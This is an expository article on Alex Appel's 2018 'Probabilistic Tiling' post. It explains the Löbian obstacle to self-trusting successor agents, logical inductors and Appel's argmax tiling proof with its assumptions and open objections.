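# "Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)" and the Löbian obstacle

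## Why an agent that relies on proofs cannot easily trust its successor

"Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)" is a short mathematical post that Alex Appel, writing as Diffractor, published in August 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. It belongs to a line of work on agents that can rewrite their own programs. Such an agent chooses its successor, the program that will act after it, which may be an edited version of itself, an exact copy or a new agent that it builds. A property of the agent *tiles* if the agent has no incentive to remove it from its successors or later selves, much as each tile on a floor repeats the pattern of the last. The most important property is the agent's goal. If the goal fails to tile, an agent that starts with a good goal may hand control of the world to a successor with a different one.

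Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, formalized the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). Their agents act only on mathematical proof, which no practical AI system does. Yudkowsky's reason for requiring proof was that small risks accumulate over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent one per cent chance of corrupting the goal, the probability that the goal survives a hundred rewrites is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves a risk of this kind at every step, but a proof removes it if the axioms are true. Proofs about programs are feasible because the inside of a computer chip is predictable enough.

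### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Let Safe(b) be the statement that action b either achieves the agent's goal or changes nothing of importance. The agent takes action b only after proving Safe(b) in T. One action it could take is to build a successor with the same rule, theory and goal. Intuitively, the agent should approve this action, because the successor is as careful as the agent itself.

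To approve a successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. If it did this by predicting and checking each action, the successor could do nothing the agent had not already thought of, and there would be little point in building it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopt the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, which says that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting its exact actions. This means the agent must reason about all the successor's possible actions at once.

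Reading the successor's code gets it part of the way. The code shows that the successor takes an action b only if T proves Safe(b). Logicians write □P for "T proves P", so the agent knows this much:

*if the successor takes b, then □Safe(b).*

What it needs is this:

*if the successor takes b, then Safe(b).*

The missing step is □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every b, which means that if T proves an action is safe, then it is safe. Anyone who believes the axioms of T will readily accept this. But the agent must prove it inside T, and the obstacle is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

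Löb's theorem: if T proves □P → P, then T already proves P.

The proof uses three facts about □. First, if T proves A, then T also proves □A. Second, T proves that □A implies □□A. Third, T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B.

1. Assume that T proves □P → P.
2. Gödel's technique for self-reference supplies a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P. Informally, L means "if this sentence is provable, then P".
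3. Since T proves L → (□L → P), the first and third facts let T prove □L → (□□L → □P).
4. By the second fact T proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □P.
5. With the assumption from step 1, T now proves □L → P.
6. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By the first fact it proves □L, and from step 5 it proves P.

The argument holds for any sentence P, including Safe(b) where b is a disastrous action. If T could prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every b, as the agent requires, T would prove that the disastrous action is safe, and the agent would be free to take it. A consistent T can prove this implication only for actions it already proves safe, and for those the agent had no need to rely on its successor. This limit is called the Löbian obstacle, and it applies whether the successor is an improved version of the agent, an exact copy, or the agent's own later self, whose future proofs the agent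 cannot endorse in advance. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency, is the special case in which P is a contradiction.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same difficulty outside arithmetic, in the logics that philosophers, economists and computer scientists commonly use to model knowledge and belief. In those logics □P means "the agent knows P" or "the agent believes P", and the three facts above hold by design. The logics of knowledge S4 and S5 also include the axiom □P → P for every P, which means that whatever an agent knows is true. The usual logic of belief, KD45, requires only that an agent's beliefs not contradict one another, but this is also a case of □P → P, where P is a contradiction. All of these logics become inconsistent once the language can express a self-referring sentence such as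 L. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid this inconsistency.

### Handing down a weaker theory

The simplest way around the obstacle is for each agent to reason in a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the same principle about T₁. An agent that reasons in T₂ can approve a successor that reasons in T₁, because T₂ includes the principle that whatever T₁ proves is true. That successor can approve a third agent that reasons in T₀ for the same reason. By Löb's theorem, the third agent cannot approve a successor that also reasons in T₀, and the sequence contains no weaker theory, so the chain ends after two handovers.

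Starting with a stronger theory only delays the last handover. An agent that begins with T₁₀₀₀ gets a thousand handovers. An agent could even begin with a theory ranked above the whole infinite series T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, but its first successor must use some particular Tₙ, which leaves only n more handovers. No infinite starting point avoids this, because the ordinals, the numbers mathematicians use to rank such theories, contain no infinite descending sequence.

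Each step down also makes the successor somewhat weaker at mathematics. A standard example is the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after every cut. The player eventually wins with any strategy. T₁ can prove this for hydras of all heights, but Peano arithmetic can prove it only for each fixed height separately. So an agent meant to build better versions of itself would build successors that can prove slightly less, and after a fixed number of generations the process would have to stop.

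### Technical escapes

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to keep the theory from weakening. One of them reverses the chain so that each theory Tₙ accepts the proofs of the next one up, Tₙ₊₁, and there is always another theory to move to. On its own, this fails because raising every index in a T₀ proof by one gives a proof in T₁, which T₀ accepts. T₀ therefore accepts its own proofs, and Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent. To prevent this, Tₙ accepts the proofs of Tₙ₊₁ only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the set theory on which most of mathematics rests. A finite calculation can check this condition for any single n. But T₀ cannot prove that it holds for every n, since that would amount to proving ZF consistent, so raising every index no longer works.

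But T₀ can still prove that it would be inconsistent if the condition held for every n. It therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, in other words that set theory contains a contradiction. An agent built on T₀ would accept as a theorem a statement that almost every mathematician thinks is false.

Another construction, called parametric polymorphism, adds to T a constant κ that stands for a whole number about which T contains no information. A new axiom permits a limited step from proof to truth. If κ is greater than zero and the theory proves a statement, then the statement holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. When a successor proves an action safe for κ steps, its builder may conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Seen from outside, κ can be as large as we like, so no fixed number of generations exhausts it. Inside the agent's reasoning, though, κ corresponds to nothing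 in the world, and it is hard to say what believing such a theory would mean. According to the paper's abstract, these methods only partly address the "underlying puzzles of rational coherence."

*Working through a small tiling result* (James Payor, 2025) takes a simpler approach. It considers a program that is asked whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. The designer wants every program in every chain of successors to keep accepting chocolate. A program is defined as good if every program in every finite chain of accepted successors that starts from it accepts chocolate. In the obvious design, the program accepts Y when it can prove that Y is good. To accept a copy of itself, it would then have to prove that provably good programs are good. If it could prove this, Löb's theorem implies that it could also prove that a program that refuses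 chocolate is good, which contradicts the definition.

Payor changes the definition. A program now counts as good if it accepts the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good, in this same new sense. The program still accepts Y when it finds a proof that Y is good. It meets the new definition itself, because it accepts the chocolate and accepts only successors it has proved good. The theory can prove this, so the program accepts its own copy. The argument shows that a proof will exist whenever a new successor turns up, instead of showing in advance that all later proofs will be correct.

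The reader of the argument, instead of the program, now has to take the step from proof to truth. It is provable in the theory that each program in the chain comes with a proof about the next. To conclude that the tenth program really accepts chocolate, the reader has to work through nested proofs, inferring at each level that what is provable is true. That requires believing that the theory is sound, which the program itself never asserts. This may be good enough for a designer who already trusts the theory.

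Payor calls the result brittle and credits the idea to a forum user named Giles, who had proposed it 13 years earlier. The new program accepts the old design and everything the old design would have accepted. But it rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, though a sensible agent would have no objection to such a successor. The program rejects it because it cannot conclude that a proof exists from a proof that one exists.

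### From proofs to probabilities

All these agents reason with certainties. When he announced the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky conceded that its content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He compared it to describing perfect chess play with unlimited computing power, which does not give you a working chess computer but does show that you understand the game. One commenter doubted that the comparison helped, arguing that there were so many possible designs for advanced AI that work on any single model had only a tiny chance of being relevant. Yudkowsky replied that a formal model at least lets people state exactly what it cannot do.

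Logical proof is monotonic, meaning that once a statement follows from some axioms, no further information can undo the proof. A cautious agent can therefore let an untrusted component search for proofs by any method and check the proofs it finds. Probabilistic reasoning is not monotonic. A body of evidence may make an action look 95 per cent safe, and one additional fact may bring that down to 10 per cent, so checking that an argument is correct does not protect the agent from relevant facts the argument omits. The 2013 paper included only a crude extension to expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and did not settle how a self-modifying agent that reasons in probabilities should make decisions.

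One advantage of using probability is that Löb's theorem fails for it. A probabilistic version of the theorem would replace "T proves P" with "the system gives P a probability of at least 1 − a", for some a below 1. Under this version, if the system can prove that P is true whenever P has such a probability, then it can prove P. But if P is a contradiction, a reasonable system can prove that it gives P a probability near zero. Since a false claim implies anything, the system can then prove "if P has a high probability, then P". A consistent system cannot prove P itself, so the probabilistic version is false. A proof-based theory cannot use the same argument, because proving that it never proves a contradiction would mean proving its own consistency.

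Löb's original argument fails at step 4 for a probabilistic system that avoids paradox. That step used the fact that □A implies □□A, which amounts to perfect knowledge of what one can prove. Such a system knows its own probabilities only approximately. It may be sure that it gives A more than 89.99 per cent while remaining unsure whether the figure is above or below exactly 90. The argument needs this margin to be zero, but it can only be made arbitrarily small.

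The theorem's failure removes a barrier, but it doesn't provide an agent that can trust its successor. Building one requires a workable way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about those same probabilities, and some reason to rely on that method. A reader of Payor's post suggested accepting successors based on a high probability of good behaviour instead of a proof. Payor asked what grounds anyone would have for trusting the probabilities on questions of safety, and named logical induction as the best approach he knew of.

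### Logical inductors

Ordinary probability theory is of little use for this purpose because it assumes that the reasoner has already drawn every logical consequence of what it knows. For example, a reasoner that has not yet computed the 87,653rd digit of π would like to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the digit being 7, but under the standard axioms that probability must be 0 or 1.

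*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence on day n is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A slow deductive process proves theorems one after another. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit, meaning that no strategy a computer can generate in polynomial time can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The paper gives an algorithm that achieves this by simulating a large collection of traders and using a fixed-point theorem each day to find prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing.

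Self-reference causes few problems for such a market. Consider, for each day n, the sentence "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents". If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and the share would be a bargain. If it were clearly above 80 cents, the share would be worthless. The prices therefore converge to 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on.

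The inductor is just as cautious about its own axioms. If it works from Peano arithmetic, its confidence that there is no contradiction within any computable length of proof approaches certainty. But the probability it assigns to the unrestricted claim that arithmetic is consistent always stays strictly between 0 and 1. So it gains from experience most of the confidence that a proof-based agent wanted, without claiming the certainty that Gödel's and Löb's theorems rule out.

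The result that matters most for tiling is Theorem 4.12.1, on expected future expectations. Let Xₙ be a quantity between 0 and 1 that the axioms pin down but that the reasoner may not yet have worked out, such as the output of a long computation, and let Eₙ be the reasoner's expectation on day n. Pick a later day m = f(n), where f is a function that is not too hard to compute. Then

Eₙ(Xₙ) − Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ)) → 0 as n grows.

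The reasoner's expectation of the quantity today approaches what it expects that expectation to be later. If it valued shares at 40 cents today while expecting to value them at 60 cents next month, a trader could buy now and sell later, and could repeat this on every similar occasion. The reasoner may well expect to change its mind, but not in a particular direction.

Theorem 4.12.4 comes closer to the step that Löb's theorem rules out. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability above p, then on that supposition it gives the sentence a probability of at least about p now. This is the probabilistic counterpart of "if I come to prove that the action is safe, then it is safe". The bound has to be approximate because of sentences such as "my later self will give this sentence a probability below one half". On the supposition that the later probability is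 one half or more, that sentence is false, so it would be unreasonable to give it a probability of one half. The theorem avoids this problem by blurring the threshold. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the same theory, describes the reasoner as having only "limited-precision access" to its later beliefs.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it wastes computing power and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. On any particular day, an inductor may be badly wrong about anything, including itself. Payor also points out that the theory guarantees only that the total distortion in the probabilities is finite, which is little reassurance to someone about to approve a specific successor.

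A logical inductor also only forms beliefs, so using one to choose a successor requires adding a rule that turns its expectations into decisions. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by the effects they would cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks them by how good the world would look to someone who learned that the agent had taken them. Under either rule, the agent compares what it expects given one action with what it expects given another, but Theorem 4.12.1 matches today's expectations with tomorrow's only on average over everything the agent might do.

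## The 2018 construction and its proof

Appel's post gives a decision rule of this kind and assumes that the agent still trusts later estimates when it supposes it is taking a particular action. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* appeared on 7 August 2018 (UTC), according to the archive of GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, linked to it a week later. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, identified Diffractor as Alex Appel in October 2018, when he discussed "Diff's tiling result" in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*. MIRI's *Research Workshops* page lists Appel among the MIRI participants in a weekend for research interns in Berkeley, about two weeks before the post appeared.

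### The theorem it built on

Appel had already written up a related theorem, crediting it only to "Sam". This is probably Sam Eisenstat, a MIRI researcher who works on logical uncertainty, decision theory and counterfactuals, according to MIRI's *Sam Eisenstat* page.

The theorem concerns an agent that chooses between two actions, 0 and 1, at every step forever. Its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence, but early actions count for more, so a long enough opening run fixes the utility almost exactly. At each step a logical inductor estimates the utility of both choices, and the agent takes the one with the higher estimate. Now suppose some efficiently computable sequence, such as alternating 0 and 1, replaces the agent's own choices for a fixed number of steps. As the inductor matures, the gain it expects from the replacement falls to zero or below. (The theorem rescales utility at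 each step, since otherwise the result would hold trivially as later actions came to matter less and less.)

Demski pointed out that this result is weaker than tiling. The agent learns not to envy another agent's actions, but it may still want to become that agent, for instance because of what the other agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. The theorem compares sequences of actions and can't represent whether one of those actions is the agent "taking a screwdriver to its internal machinery".

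### The agent

In Appel's construction, every decision includes choosing a successor. A policy is a program that takes no input and outputs an action and the policy that will act next. Running a policy, then the policy it outputs, and so on, produces an endless sequence of actions.

At step n the agent looks at every pair of an action x and a successor policy π, and picks the pair with the highest expected utility. In a slightly simplified notation, the argmax policy Mₙ is

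Mₙ = argmax over (x, π) of Eₙ( U(hₙ, x, s(π)) | aₙ = x ).

The symbols have these meanings:

- x ranges over the available actions, and π over Πₙ, the finite list of policies the agent considers at step n.
- hₙ is the sequence of actions before step n, on the understanding that argmax policies chose all of them.
- s(π) is the endless sequence of actions that follows if π takes over.
- U is the utility function, which takes the complete sequence of actions and returns a number between 0 and 1.
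- Eₙ is the expected value according to the agent's probabilities at step n. These may come from a logical inductor, though the construction doesn't require one.
- aₙ is the action the agent takes at step n, so the part after the vertical bar means "supposing that the action I take now is x".

That last part makes this an EDT agent. A CDT agent would instead put x into the utility function and leave its beliefs about its own choice unchanged. The formula refers to the future only through the code of π, so the agent never has to write out the infinite sequence s(π), and the expression stays short enough to reason about.

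Before it maximises, the agent observes its previous action. It runs every policy on the previous step's list to find which action and successor each one outputs, and adds those successors to the new list. Finally, it works through the proof below so that its probabilities reflect the result.

### Abstract and concrete expected utility

The proof depends on the difference between describing an action and naming it. "Whatever I do next" and "action 4" may turn out to be the same action, but an agent that hasn't yet decided can value them differently. Let k be the name of the action that Mₙ will in fact take, and write Mₙ′ for whatever successor Mₙ picks. The first assumption is that abstract and concrete expected utility agree:

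Eₙ( U(hₙ, s(Mₙ)) ) = Eₙ( U(hₙ, k, s(Mₙ′)) | aₙ = k ).

On the left, the agent follows the argmax policy from step n onwards. On the right, it supposes that it takes the specific action k and then continues with the same policy.

CDT fails this condition in a game of matching pennies against a perfect predictor. The agent picks heads or tails and scores 1 if the predictor fails to match its choice. The predictor never fails, so the agent always scores 0. After each round, a CDT agent concludes that the other choice would have won. It drifts towards whichever side it least expects itself to pick, until its choices look random even to itself. It then assigns probability 1/2 to picking heads. Since heads would win if it were about to pick tails, it expects 1/2 from heads, and by the same reasoning 1/2 from tails. But it expects 0 from "I take an action", because it knows that it always loses.

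Demski added a third option, to decline the game and receive 1/4. The CDT agent rejects this option to try for 1/2 and gets nothing. (Demski's text has "EDT" here, but the argument only works for CDT.) An EDT agent takes the 1/4 because it considers what happens if it really makes each choice, and so expects 0 from both heads and tails.

An agent could meet the condition by predicting its own action accurately, since "whatever I do" would then already mean "action 4". Demski noted that no designer can guarantee this. For example, someone might offer the agent $100 minus an amount that grows with how strongly it expected the action it takes, which rewards it for being unpredictable to itself. The condition also holds if the agent's causal expectations equal its evidential ones. All the actions it thinks it might take must then look about equally good, since otherwise it could predict which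 one it would choose. Learning which one it takes therefore does not change the expected utility.

Appel thought a logical inductor probably satisfies the condition in the limit. If the condition's two sides had different prices, a trader could buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. Once the agent acted, the two sides would be provably equal, and the trader would collect the difference in price.

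### A fair environment

The second assumption is that finding out which action the agent takes is not itself bad news about that action. For every policy π, if b is the name of the action π takes and π′ is the successor it picks, then

Eₙ( U(hₙ, b, s(π′)) ) = Eₙ( U(hₙ, b, s(π′)) | aₙ = b ).

The predictor in matching pennies breaks this rule even for an EDT agent. Before choosing, the agent may think heads and tails equally likely, so the expected score from putting "heads" into the game is 1/2. But conditional on the agent itself picking heads, the expected score is 0. If the predictor runs a fixed copy of the original agent, the agent has a good reason to self-modify, because a successor that did the opposite of what the original would have done would win every round.

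An environment can be unfair even when utility depends only on actions, because it can contain a built-in predictor of the argmax policy. Utility is then still a function of the actions, but it penalises whatever the argmax policy would choose. Appel gave this example in reply to a reader of the post, who had objected that such a utility function already guarantees fairness.

### Strategy stealing

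Even a fair environment can give the agent a reason to hand control to a different policy. Appel's example is an environment that rewards the "hamster dance". Suppose the agent gets 1 for the correct next move and 0 for any other, and is 80 per cent sure that the next move is to raise its left arm. It expects 0.8 from raising its left arm. It is also certain that another available policy knows the dance, so it expects 1 from "whatever that policy does". Handing over control therefore looks better to the agent than any action it can name.

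The remedy is to run the dancing policy for one move and see what comes out. If the output is "left arm", the agent now expects 1 from raising its left arm, and it can make the move without becoming the dancing policy. Appel's third assumption is that the agent can always do this:

if π is in Πₙ₋₁ and is not the argmax policy, then π′ is in Πₙ, and the agent has computed the action of π by step n.

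The requirement about π′ matters because copying a single move isn't always enough, since the dancing policy's plan may succeed only if successors keep following it. With π′ on the list, the agent at step n can make the same move and hand over to the same successor, which reproduces everything the dancing policy would go on to do. It can also copy one move at a time and drop the plan later if it finds something better.

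### Conditional future-trust

The fourth assumption connects today's estimates with tomorrow's. For a statement φ,

Eₙ₋₁( Eₙ(U) | φ ) = Eₙ₋₁( U | φ ).

The equation means that, supposing φ is true, the agent's best guess today of tomorrow's estimate of the utility equals its best guess today of the utility itself. The logical inductor theorem on expected future expectations gives an approximate version without φ. Appel called the equation "emphatically false in general" for arbitrary φ.

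For example, suppose the utility is 1 if a coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, and let φ be "the coin lands heads". Today's expected utility given φ, the right side of the equation, is 1. But if the agent doesn't see the coin until next year, tomorrow's estimate will be 1/2 whichever way it landed, so the left side is 1/2. If the agent sees the coin before making tomorrow's estimate, both sides equal 1.

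Appel therefore requires the agent to know by step n whether φ is true. The proof uses only one kind of φ, "the action I take today is x", and the agent will have observed its action by then. Even with this restriction, Appel was not certain that logical inductors satisfy the equation in the limit, but thought it "extremely plausible".

### The proof

The idea behind the proof is that tomorrow's argmax agent can do anything a rival could do tomorrow, so it will do at least as well by its own estimates. Today's agent knows this and trusts those estimates.

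Call step n − 1 today and step n tomorrow. Write h for the actions before today and φ for "today's action is x". Suppose, for contradiction, that some pair (x, ρ) has a strictly higher expected utility today than every pair that hands over to Mₙ. In particular it beats the pair with the same action x:

Eₙ₋₁( U(h, x, s(ρ)) | φ ) > Eₙ₋₁( U(h, x, s(Mₙ)) | φ ).

Today's agent supposes φ and reasons about tomorrow. Let k and σ be the action and successor that Mₙ will pick, whatever they turn out to be, and let b and ρ′ be the action and successor that ρ would pick.

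1. By strategy stealing, (b, ρ′) is one of tomorrow's options. Since Mₙ picks the option with the highest expected utility,
Eₙ( U(hₙ, k, s(σ)) | aₙ = k ) ≥ Eₙ( U(hₙ, b, s(ρ′)) | aₙ = b ).
2. On the left, replace the specific policy σ with Mₙ′, "whatever successor Mₙ picks". The equality of abstract and concrete expected utility permits this, although the assumption as stated covers only the action and Appel extends the same reasoning to the successor.
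3. By the same equality, now exactly as stated, replace the named action k with "whatever Mₙ does". The left side becomes Eₙ( U(hₙ, s(Mₙ)) ).
4. On the right, fairness removes the supposition that the agent takes b, which leaves Eₙ( U(hₙ, b, s(ρ′)) ).
5. By strategy stealing, tomorrow's agent will have computed that ρ's action is b. It can therefore replace b with "whatever ρ does", and the right side becomes Eₙ( U(hₙ, s(ρ)) ).
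6. On both sides hₙ consists of h followed by today's action. Given φ that action is x, and tomorrow's agent will have observed it. So
Eₙ( U(h, x, s(Mₙ)) ) ≥ Eₙ( U(h, x, s(ρ)) ).
7. Today's agent has now proved that φ implies the inequality in step 6. The construction requires its expectations to respect such proofs: if it proves that φ implies X ≥ c, then its expectation of X given φ is at least c. Taking X to be the left side of the inequality minus the right side, and c to be 0, gives
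Eₙ₋₁( Eₙ( U(h, x, s(Mₙ)) ) | φ ) ≥ Eₙ₋₁( Eₙ( U(h, x, s(ρ)) ) | φ ).
8. Conditional future-trust removes the inner expectation on each side:
Eₙ₋₁( U(h, x, s(Mₙ)) | φ ) ≥ Eₙ₋₁( U(h, x, s(ρ)) | φ ).

This contradicts the supposition, so no such pair exists.

The argument rules out a strict preference for a successor of another kind, but such a successor could still tie with the argmax policy, and the agent might then hand over to it. Appel therefore adds a rule that breaks ties in favor of the argmax policy. With this rule, if the agent is an argmax policy at the first step and all the assumptions hold at every step, every later agent is also an argmax policy. Each one is defined with the same utility function U, so the goal is passed on too. The result also confirms that argmax policies chose all the past actions, as hₙ presupposes.

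The chain has no fixed length, and unlike with the descending theories T₂, T₁ and T₀, no generation has to reason in a weaker system than the one before. The proof also satisfies the Vingean principle. If today's agent estimates that a rival policy is worth 0.7, it concludes that the argmax policy is worth at least 0.7 without knowing which action k or which successor σ tomorrow's agent will choose.

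### Where the self-trust comes from

By the end of step 6, Appel's agent has worked out from the definition of the argmax policy that tomorrow's agent will rate that policy at least as highly as the rival. It still has to get from that rating to the utility itself, which is its version of the gap between "provably safe" and "safe".

Conditional future-trust supplies this step. It is an assumed property of the agent's expectations rather than something the agent proves. It is also much weaker than soundness, because tomorrow's estimate may be badly wrong, and today's may be wrong in the same way. The equation excludes only errors that the agent can already foresee today, such as overrating a plan by 0.1 tomorrow.

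The construction still relies on proof, because the agent itself derives step 6. To do this, today's agent must be able to prove that the first three assumptions hold for tomorrow's estimates, and it isn't enough for them to be true. The post leaves this requirement implicit.

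## What the proof leaves unsolved

Appel published the proof hoping it would get "a good kicking", and ended *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* with several reasons for finding it unsatisfactory. Most come from the difference between the agent in the proof, whose expectations satisfy every equation exactly, and an agent that has to learn its expectations from experience.

### Exploration

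Learning agents usually take exploration steps, occasional actions whose purpose is to learn something and not to get the best result now. The argmax agent has a particular need for them because of how it values an action. Its expected utility given action x is a fraction,

E(U | a = x) = E(U · 1[a = x]) / P(a = x),

where 1[a = x] equals 1 if the agent takes x and 0 otherwise. If the agent gives x a probability of one in a thousand, an error of only 0.0002 in the numerator moves the answer by 0.2. If the probability is zero, the fraction has no value at all. Exploration keeps the denominator from vanishing, but it mustn't fade too fast. The guarantees for logical inductors apply only if the probabilities of taking x add up to infinity over all steps. A rate of 1/n at step n is enough. A rate of 1/n² is not, since it adds up to fewer than two expected trials in the whole of time.

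Without exploration, a mistaken belief about an action can also persist because it keeps the agent from taking that action. In the cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between two paths and slightly prefers the left one. It would go right almost only if a cosmic ray had damaged its computer. It therefore treats "I go right" as evidence of damage, expects the right-hand path to turn out badly, and keeps going left without ever learning that the right-hand path is fine.

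Yet exploration breaks the first step of the proof, which relies on tomorrow's agent picking the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose the agent explores one time in a hundred, and each random action lowers utility by 0.5 on average. An identical successor that never explores would then have an expected utility 0.005 higher, so today's agent has a reason to prefer it. Appel called this "a weird tension", because the proof also needs exploration to make its conditional expectations meaningful. Appel also compared it with AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment. With exploration added, AIXI is no longer the best policy by its own starting beliefs.

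### Exact equalities and what the agent must know

The proof replaces one expectation with another eight times, counting both sides of the inequality, and treats each replacement as exact. Logical inductors achieve such equalities only in the limit. If each replacement were off by up to 0.001, the agent could prefer a rival successor by as much as 0.008, and the tie-breaking rule would not help because the two options would no longer be tied. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up on a different tiling theorem, replaces one exact assumption with a gap that vanishes on average.

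The argument requires that today's agent be able to prove the assumptions about tomorrow's estimates. Appel does not discuss whether it could, but the proof suggests that this is a demanding requirement. Suppose tomorrow's environment is fair, but today's agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it contains a predictor that punishes argmax policies. The agent may well choose a different successor, even though no such predictor exists.

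Strategy stealing is easy to verify, since the agent can read in its own code that it will run every policy on the previous list. Fairness and the equality of abstract and concrete expected utility are harder to verify because they concern numbers that tomorrow's estimates will produce, and calculating those numbers today would defeat the purpose of trusting a successor. The general theorems about logical inductors don't help with a particular day, and they also assume consistent axioms. They imply that the price of a provable sentence approaches 1 and the price of a refutable one approaches 0, which is impossible if some sentence is both. An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic therefore cannot prove all of these theorems about an inductor based on Peano arithmetic, since that would prove Peano arithmetic consistent. This brings back a little of the original difficulty with self-trust.

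High confidence could nearly replace proof. Suppose that, given today's action, the agent is 99 per cent sure that tomorrow's estimates will favour the argmax policy over the rival. Utility lies between 0 and 1, so the argmax policy can fall behind by at most 1 in the remaining 1 per cent of cases, and by at most 0.01 on average. Such an agent would come close to tiling, but Appel's theorem requires certainty because it rules out any preference for a rival.

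### Two decision problems

The agent follows EDT, and Appel thought it "quite unclear" what the agent would do in Parfit's hitchhiker. In this problem, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $100 on arrival. The driver is very good at predicting people and takes only those who will pay. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying. An EDT agent that knows it has arrived would keep the money, so the driver leaves the agent in the desert. If the agent could rewrite itself beforehand, it would want a successor that pays, which is the sort of change a tiling theorem has to rule out.

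The policies in Appel's construction take no input, so the agent has no observations that its later actions could have influenced. Appel wanted to extend the theorem to cases with such observations, even if the result fell short of updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent acts as it would have committed to act before learning anything. Demski later developed tiling results for several versions of UDT in *Understanding Trust*.

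The procrastination paradox is a different problem, in which an agent trusts its successor too readily. The agent has to press a button eventually but does better the longer it waits. Suppose pressing at step k is worth 1 − 1/k and never pressing is worth 0. At step 10 the agent can press and get 0.9, or leave the button to its successor. If it trusts the successor to press later, it waits. Each successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, and they get the worst possible result even though waiting looked better at every step.

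Appel did not know how the agent would behave in the button problem. Sam's theorem excludes this problem by requiring that a long enough opening run of actions determine the utility almost exactly. No opening run does so here, since a million steps of waiting may still end in a score near 1 or a score of 0. Appel's theorem has no explicit requirement of this kind, and even if every agent in the chain is guaranteed to be an argmax policy, the chain may still do badly.

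### The dispute over future-trust

A sharper challenge in the post's comments concerns conditional future-trust, the assumption that lets today's agent rely on tomorrow's estimates when it supposes some statement φ. Appel had proposed that the assumption holds when tomorrow's probabilities are certain to assign 1 to φ if and only if φ is true. A reader replied that logical inductors don't behave this way, giving as a counterexample any true sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. An inductor pays out on bets on a sentence when its theory proves it, as *betting on what is un falsifiable and un verifiable* explains, but it also assigns probabilities to undecidable sentences, and these never reach 1, even in the limit.

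Appel answered that the claim was never about all true sentences. The proof uses only sentences of the form "today's action is x", which the agent can check. The reader pointed out that the agent must know the answer by day n, not just be able to check it eventually, and Appel agreed. In the earlier coin example, the agent is sure to see the coin next year, but that is too late for tomorrow's estimate.

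The same reader suggested a substitute that moves the condition φ from outside tomorrow's estimate to inside it:

Eₙ₋₁( Eₙ(U | φ) ) = Eₙ₋₁( U | φ ).

This handles the unseen coin, because tomorrow's estimate of the utility *given heads* will be 1 whether or not the agent has looked, so both sides equal 1. Appel objected that the substitute does not fit the proof. Today's agent assumes φ and derives, under that assumption, an inequality between tomorrow's ordinary estimates. When it turns this inequality into an expectation, φ has to stay outside the inner estimate.

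The substitute can also fail in cases the proof needs. If the coin lands tails and tomorrow's agent sees it, computing "the utility given heads" requires that agent to condition on something it knows to be false, which means dividing by zero. The substitute can fail even without a division by zero. Suppose a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time reports on the coin tomorrow, and the utility is 1 if the report is "heads" and 0 otherwise. Given heads, today's estimate is 0.9. But tomorrow's agent will have heard the report, so its estimate given heads will be 1 or 0. Today each is equally likely, so the left side is 1/2 rather than 0.9.

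So Appel had good reason to keep the original form, but later in the thread reported being "less confident in conditional future-trust for all conditionals" than before. Appel promised to work out where it goes wrong, but the thread contains no such account. Neither side produced a proof or a counterexample for the narrow case that the proof uses, an action that the agent observes by the next day.

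The argument about fairness ended in agreement. After Appel gave the example of a built-in predictor, the reader restated the assumption more clearly. The agent is uncertain what utility each sequence of actions will produce, and fairness requires that this utility be uncorrelated with certain facts about what the policies output. A predictor creates such a correlation, because an agent that learns the argmax policy picks heads also learns that heads will lose.

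In another exchange, the reader thought it was a mistake to search through programs, since infinite action sequences form a better-behaved space when the utility function is continuous. Appel explained that the agent searches only a finite list of programs that stop within a reasonable time, and that the list can grow. The reader replied that every policy on such a list might be far from the best one. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares the argmax policy only with the other policies on the list.

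### The nine earlier obstacles

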